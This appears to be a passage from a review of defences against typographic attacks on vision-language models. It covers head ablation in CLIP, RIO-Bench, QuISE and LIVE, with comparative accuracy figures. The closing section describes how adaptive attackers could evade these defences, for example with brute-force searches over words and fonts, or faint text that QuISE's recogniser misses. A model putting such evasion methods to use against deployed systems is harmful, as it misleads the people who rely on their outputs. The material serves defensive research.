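A head could attend to text without affecting the model's answer, so Hufe and colleagues tested for an effect. They fixed the weight that the chosen heads give the class token at α and rescaled the patch weights to sum to 1 − α. A higher α therefore lets less information flow from the patches to the class token. Misleading words had less effect when α was raised and more when it was lowered, which is good evidence that the heads carry information about the words into the embedding.

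### Switching the heads off

The defence works through the heads in order, starting with the highest score. It switches off a head if doing so makes the model more accurate on images with misleading words, and otherwise skips it. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images would fall by a percentage point or more, or after ten skips in a row. A switched-off head no longer adds anything to the class token, but it still passes information between patches. The defence switches off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 26 of 576 in the largest.

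Across five sizes of OpenCLIP, accuracy on RTA-100 rose by 12 to 17 points. Accuracy on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, fell by less than a point or rose slightly. The largest loss on any ordinary dataset was 1.7 points, on one of aircraft types.

Hufe and colleagues tested a much simpler defence, using a text detector to find the words in each image and blurring them before classification. On ImageNet-100 images with typed words, blurring was 2 to 11 points more accurate than Dyslexify for all five models. It changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 0.3 points.

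Blurring requires running the detector on every image, while switching off heads adds no work once someone has chosen them. The test may also favour blurring, because clear typed letters are easy for a detector to find, and handwriting on a crumpled note could be harder. Still, for anyone who mainly wants accuracy, blurring is the baseline that more complicated defences need to beat.

### Scoring what a head passes on

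Dyslexify's score measures where a head attends, but two heads can attend to the same word and copy different information from it. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) scores both where a head attends and what information it copies.

A head copies a vector vⱼ from patch j with weight Aⱼ. Choose a direction u in the space of these vectors, which might stand for some feature of the picture. Patch j contains an amount Vⱼ = vⱼ · u of this feature, and the head passes on a total of F = Σⱼ Aⱼ · Vⱼ. If the head's raw attention score for patch j, called sⱼ, rises slightly, F changes at the rate

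∂F/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ · (Vⱼ − F)

This is large when the head already attends to the patch and the patch contains more of the feature than the weighted average, F. Liu and colleagues calculate the rate for every patch and set negative values to zero. They then average over the patches with text, which gives M(text), and over the remaining patches, which gives M(rest). The head's text score for that direction is

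text score = M(text) / (M(text) + M(rest))

If M(text) is 0.03 and M(rest) is 0.01, the score is 0.75. A score of 0.5 means text and other patches matter equally.

The researchers don't know in advance which direction represents lettering, so they try many random directions and average the scores instead of training a program to find the right one. They score heads only in the last fifth of the layers, where earlier work had found that concepts emerge. By default, they choose heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average, and block the class token's attention to the patches in those heads. This is the same as setting α to 1 in Dyslexify's test.

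Choosing the heads took less than a minute for each of the five models and used only 1,280 images, with text pasted on at known positions. Dyslexify took about an hour for the smallest model when it used all of ImageNet-100's training images, though on a different processor.

### How the defences compare

Liu and colleagues also made a test set, IN-100-Text, by using an image-editing model to add a wrong class name to each ImageNet-100 picture. The lettering was in one of seven styles, so that it fitted the scene. The table compares average accuracy for the same five sizes of CLIP.

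| | RTA-100 | Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs | PAINT's photographs | IN-100-Text | ImageNet-100 without added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

The models average 55.1% on RTA-100 without any defence, so all three methods help, and none lowers accuracy much on ordinary images. But in this comparison Dyslexify used only 0.1% of the ImageNet training images to choose its heads. It had scored 68.5% on RTA-100 with the full ImageNet-100 training set. Against that score, the new method's lead shrinks from 4.7 points to 3.2. For ViT-L/14, the full-data version of Dyslexify was better than the new method, at 71.0% against 68.9%.

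The new method's best result on RTA-100 was with ViT-H/14, which still chose the written word for 14.4% of the photographs, down from 42.0%.

The gains in generative models are tiny compared with those for CLIP. Liu and colleagues applied their method to the image encoders of seven versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, and asked multiple-choice questions about objects in images with misleading words. Average accuracy rose by 0.01 to 1.7 percentage points, with the largest gain for Gemma 3 4B, from 44.4% to 46.1%. The paper's abstract describes the gains in generative models as substantial.

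Hufe and colleagues had already given a likely reason, which is that models such as LLaVA use the vectors of the individual patches. Text can therefore reach the language model without passing through the class token. Liu and colleagues switch off the chosen heads for every patch in generative models, but other heads and earlier layers may still carry the words. Many of these encoders also have no class token, so Liu's team chose the heads using the vector for the top-left corner of the picture, which may be a poor substitute.

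### What a model loses if it cannot read

Words in an image can also help a model tell cream soda from root beer or a café from a pharmacy. If these defences make the model ignore every label, it loses this evidence, and accurate labels are probably far more common than misleading ones.

Protecting a model against misleading text can greatly reduce its ability to read. Hufe and colleagues tested their protected models on pictures of single words, with a short list of possible answers for each. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, and the largest model's from 74.8% to 54.5%. The researchers recommend the protected models only where misleading text is a greater danger than losing the ability to read.

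Skin cancer detection may not require a model to read text, since a photograph of a mole rarely needs a caption. Hufe and colleagues applied Dyslexify to a CLIP model for skin lesions. On one set of melanoma images, misleading text had lowered the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the defence raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on the images without added text stayed about the same. The defence is less suitable for a shopping assistant or a self-driving car, which has more need to read text.

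A possible answer to the objection is that whether a model uses text in an image should depend on the question. For example, the model should read a note if someone asks what the note says, and ignore it if someone asks what object is next to it. Westerhoff and colleagues' LLaVA results suggest that a model can read well and still resist misleading text.

### RIO-Bench: when to read and when to ignore

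In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have encouraged models to ignore all text by testing defences only on object recognition. Their benchmark, RIO-Bench, tests models on both objects and text. It uses TextVQA, a collection of questions about text in pictures, because those pictures also have object labels. Models answer both kinds of question with and without a misleading word added to the picture, which gives four tests.

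For questions about objects, the added word names something that is not in the picture. The hardest words name things closely related to the real object. For questions about text, a language model writes a plausible wrong answer, such as "Go" where the sign says "Stop". The program places this answer away from the real text so that a person could still answer the question.

Waseda and colleagues also trained models on such images. They trained one version only on questions about objects with misleading words, and another, RIO-RT, on both object and text questions about the same scenes. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The object questions had four options, and the text questions were open-ended.

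| | Objects | Objects, misleading word | Text | Text, misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.5 | 73.7 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| Prompt that asks the model to reason first | 86.1 | 71.4 | 46.1 | 42.1 |
| Training on object questions | 97.6 | 98.1 | 30.3 | 22.6 |
| RIO-RT | 97.4 | 97.9 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

Training on object questions alone almost eliminated object mistakes, but the model lost much of its ability to answer questions about text. The loss was larger for the 13B version, whose score on text without misleading words fell from 54.5 to 15.3. RIO-RT resisted misleading words as well as the model trained only on object questions, and it read text better than the original model.

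The prompt comes from Cheng and colleagues, who had found that asking the model for a description first helped. Here the prompt lowered the 7B model's score on object questions with misleading words by 2 points and raised the 13B model's by 10. It made both models worse at reading.

RIO-RT's results are impressive, but the test may overstate them. The misleading word is always one of the wrong options, so a trained model could learn to reject any option that it sees written in the picture. The 7B model may have done this, because its scores are slightly higher with a misleading word than without one, and highest for the words that had been hardest. A model that did this would misclassify a correctly labelled bottle.

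This cannot explain all of the improvement, because RIO-RT also helped when Waseda and colleagues asked the model to name objects without giving it options. It raised the score for these answers from 35.3 to 52.9. The score rewards similarity to the right name and subtracts similarity to the misleading one.

Second, the same procedure produced the misleading words for training and testing, so RIO-RT may do less well with other kinds of text. Extra practice with TextVQA questions could also explain part of its improvement in reading. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so users of most commercial models can't apply it.

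### QuISE: replacing text that the question does not need

In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) protect a model by editing the image, so they need access only to the model's answers. They first tested which edits help, using 600 images with misleading text and two generative models. Accuracy averaged 57% with the misleading text and 89% without it. Changing the text's appearance, such as its font, angle or contrast, raised accuracy to 65%. Changing or removing its meaning raised accuracy to 87%.

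The mild blurring in this experiment left the words readable, so the result does not conflict with Hufe and colleagues' success with heavy blurring.

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced the misleading words with four kinds of text. Text unrelated to the question interfered least, and it made little difference whether that text matched the picture.

QuISE uses these findings in several steps. A text-recognition program and the model itself find the words in the picture, and the model selects those that might affect its answer. The program replaces them with words unrelated to the question and the picture, and does this twice with different replacements. The model answers the question for both edited pictures. If y₀ is its answer for the original picture and y₁ and y₂ are those for the edited ones, then

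final answer = y₁ if y₁ and y₂ are valid and agree, and y₀ otherwise

For example, the word "taxi" on the clock's note might be replaced with "theory" in one image and "custom" in another. When asked to name the object, the model should answer "clock" both times, so "clock" is the final answer. When asked to read the note, it gives two different answers, so QuISE keeps the original answer, "taxi".

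The next table shows accuracy on images with misleading text. The first two columns of results are for SCAM's handwritten notes. The last two combine SCAM's handwritten and typed words with two other sets of attacks.

| | Handwritten notes | With QuISE | All attacks | With QuISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.7% | 98.6% | 46.8% | 78.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 92.9% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 73.3% |
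| InternVL3.5 8B | 78.7% | 95.6% | 33.2% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1% | 99.7% | 72.7% | 85.8% |

More than half of all the attacks use text that a model wrote to mislead, as in the work by Qraitem and colleagues. These attacks had reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy to 17.1%, and QuISE raised it to 63.7%. QuISE's gains are far larger than those from switching off attention heads in generative models. The two methods were tested on different models and questions, but the gap is so wide that editing the picture is probably the better approach for generative models.

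Lu and colleagues report that, of the answers that were already correct despite the misleading text, QuISE made only 0.5% to 1.1% wrong. It also did not reduce accuracy on about 3,000 ordinary photographs of aircraft, food and other objects. But these photographs are an easy test, because QuISE leaves a picture alone if it finds no text that could affect the answer.

QuISE lowers accuracy when a question depends on the text in a picture. On questions about text in ordinary pictures, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its original score when QuISE checked that the answers for two edited pictures agreed, but only 40% when QuISE used a single edited picture. The check can still fail if the model makes the same wrong guess twice. For example, if QuISE replaces the sign on a pharmacy, the model might answer "café" for both edited pictures, and this would override a correct answer based on the sign.

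Adding a third edited picture and requiring all three answers to agree raised the share to 83% but corrected slightly fewer of the errors caused by attacks. Each extra picture also requires another call to the model, in addition to the calls for finding the text and checking the replacements.

### Giving the image encoder the question

In CLIP and LLaVA, the image encoder processes the picture without receiving the question. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (Mao, Lin and Chu, 2026) changes this with a method called LIVE. LIVE starts with SigLIP, whose text encoder turns an instruction into a vector that the image encoder processes together with the image patches. The same picture can therefore have one embedding for "What is the fruit?" and another for "What is the text?"

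To train it, Mao and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions and answers about ImageNet pictures, which gave 16.4 million examples. Let z be the embedding of a picture with its question, and a the embedding of an answer. For each combination, training lowers

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−y · (t · (z · a) + b))) )

Here y is 1 if the answer belongs to that picture and question and −1 if it does not, and t and b are learned numbers. This loss treats every combination as a separate yes-or-no decision, unlike CLIP's loss.

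The instruction changes what the encoder attends to. For an apple with an "iPod" label, asking for the text directs attention to the label, and asking for the fruit directs it to the apple. The researchers also wrote wrong class names on ImageNet photographs. When they asked for the written name, LIVE was 39.0% accurate, compared with 10.5% for the original encoder, which cannot receive instructions.

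Protection against misleading text was much weaker. With the instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?", LIVE named 51.5% of the labelled objects correctly, compared with 48.3% for the original encoder. It seems easier to make an encoder look for text than ignore it.

LIVE's general accuracy also depends heavily on the wording of the instruction. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it scored 49.3% without an instruction and 68.2% with "Classify the main object.", the best instruction Gemini found in a search. Reliable answers would require good wording for each task, and Mao and colleagues say they have no systematic way to find it.

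### Attackers who know the defence

The scores for all these defences come from attacks that were not designed to bypass them. This is a serious gap, because stronger attacks have often broken defences against other adversarial inputs.

Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that testing against such attackers is standard practice but say it is not feasible here. An attacker who alters pixels can calculate how each small change affects the answer. Words don't change gradually, so an attacker can't use the same calculation to find a more effective word.

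This shows that attackers can't use one kind of search, but they can still try thousands of words, fonts and positions on a protected model and keep those that work. Goh and colleagues found some of their attack words with this kind of search. Nara and Matsui's pen strokes show that an attacker can also adjust marks gradually until they resemble a word.

A similar search could look for lettering that still affects the embedding through the remaining heads in models protected by Dyslexify or the method of Liu and colleagues. The photographs that still mislead these models would be a good starting point.

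QuISE has a different weakness, because it returns the model's original answer whenever it fails to find the text. An attacker only needs writing that the model can read but the text-recognition program misses. Very faint letters might work, as might symbols like the dollar signs that made CLIP label an image "piggy bank", since a program that looks for words could miss them.
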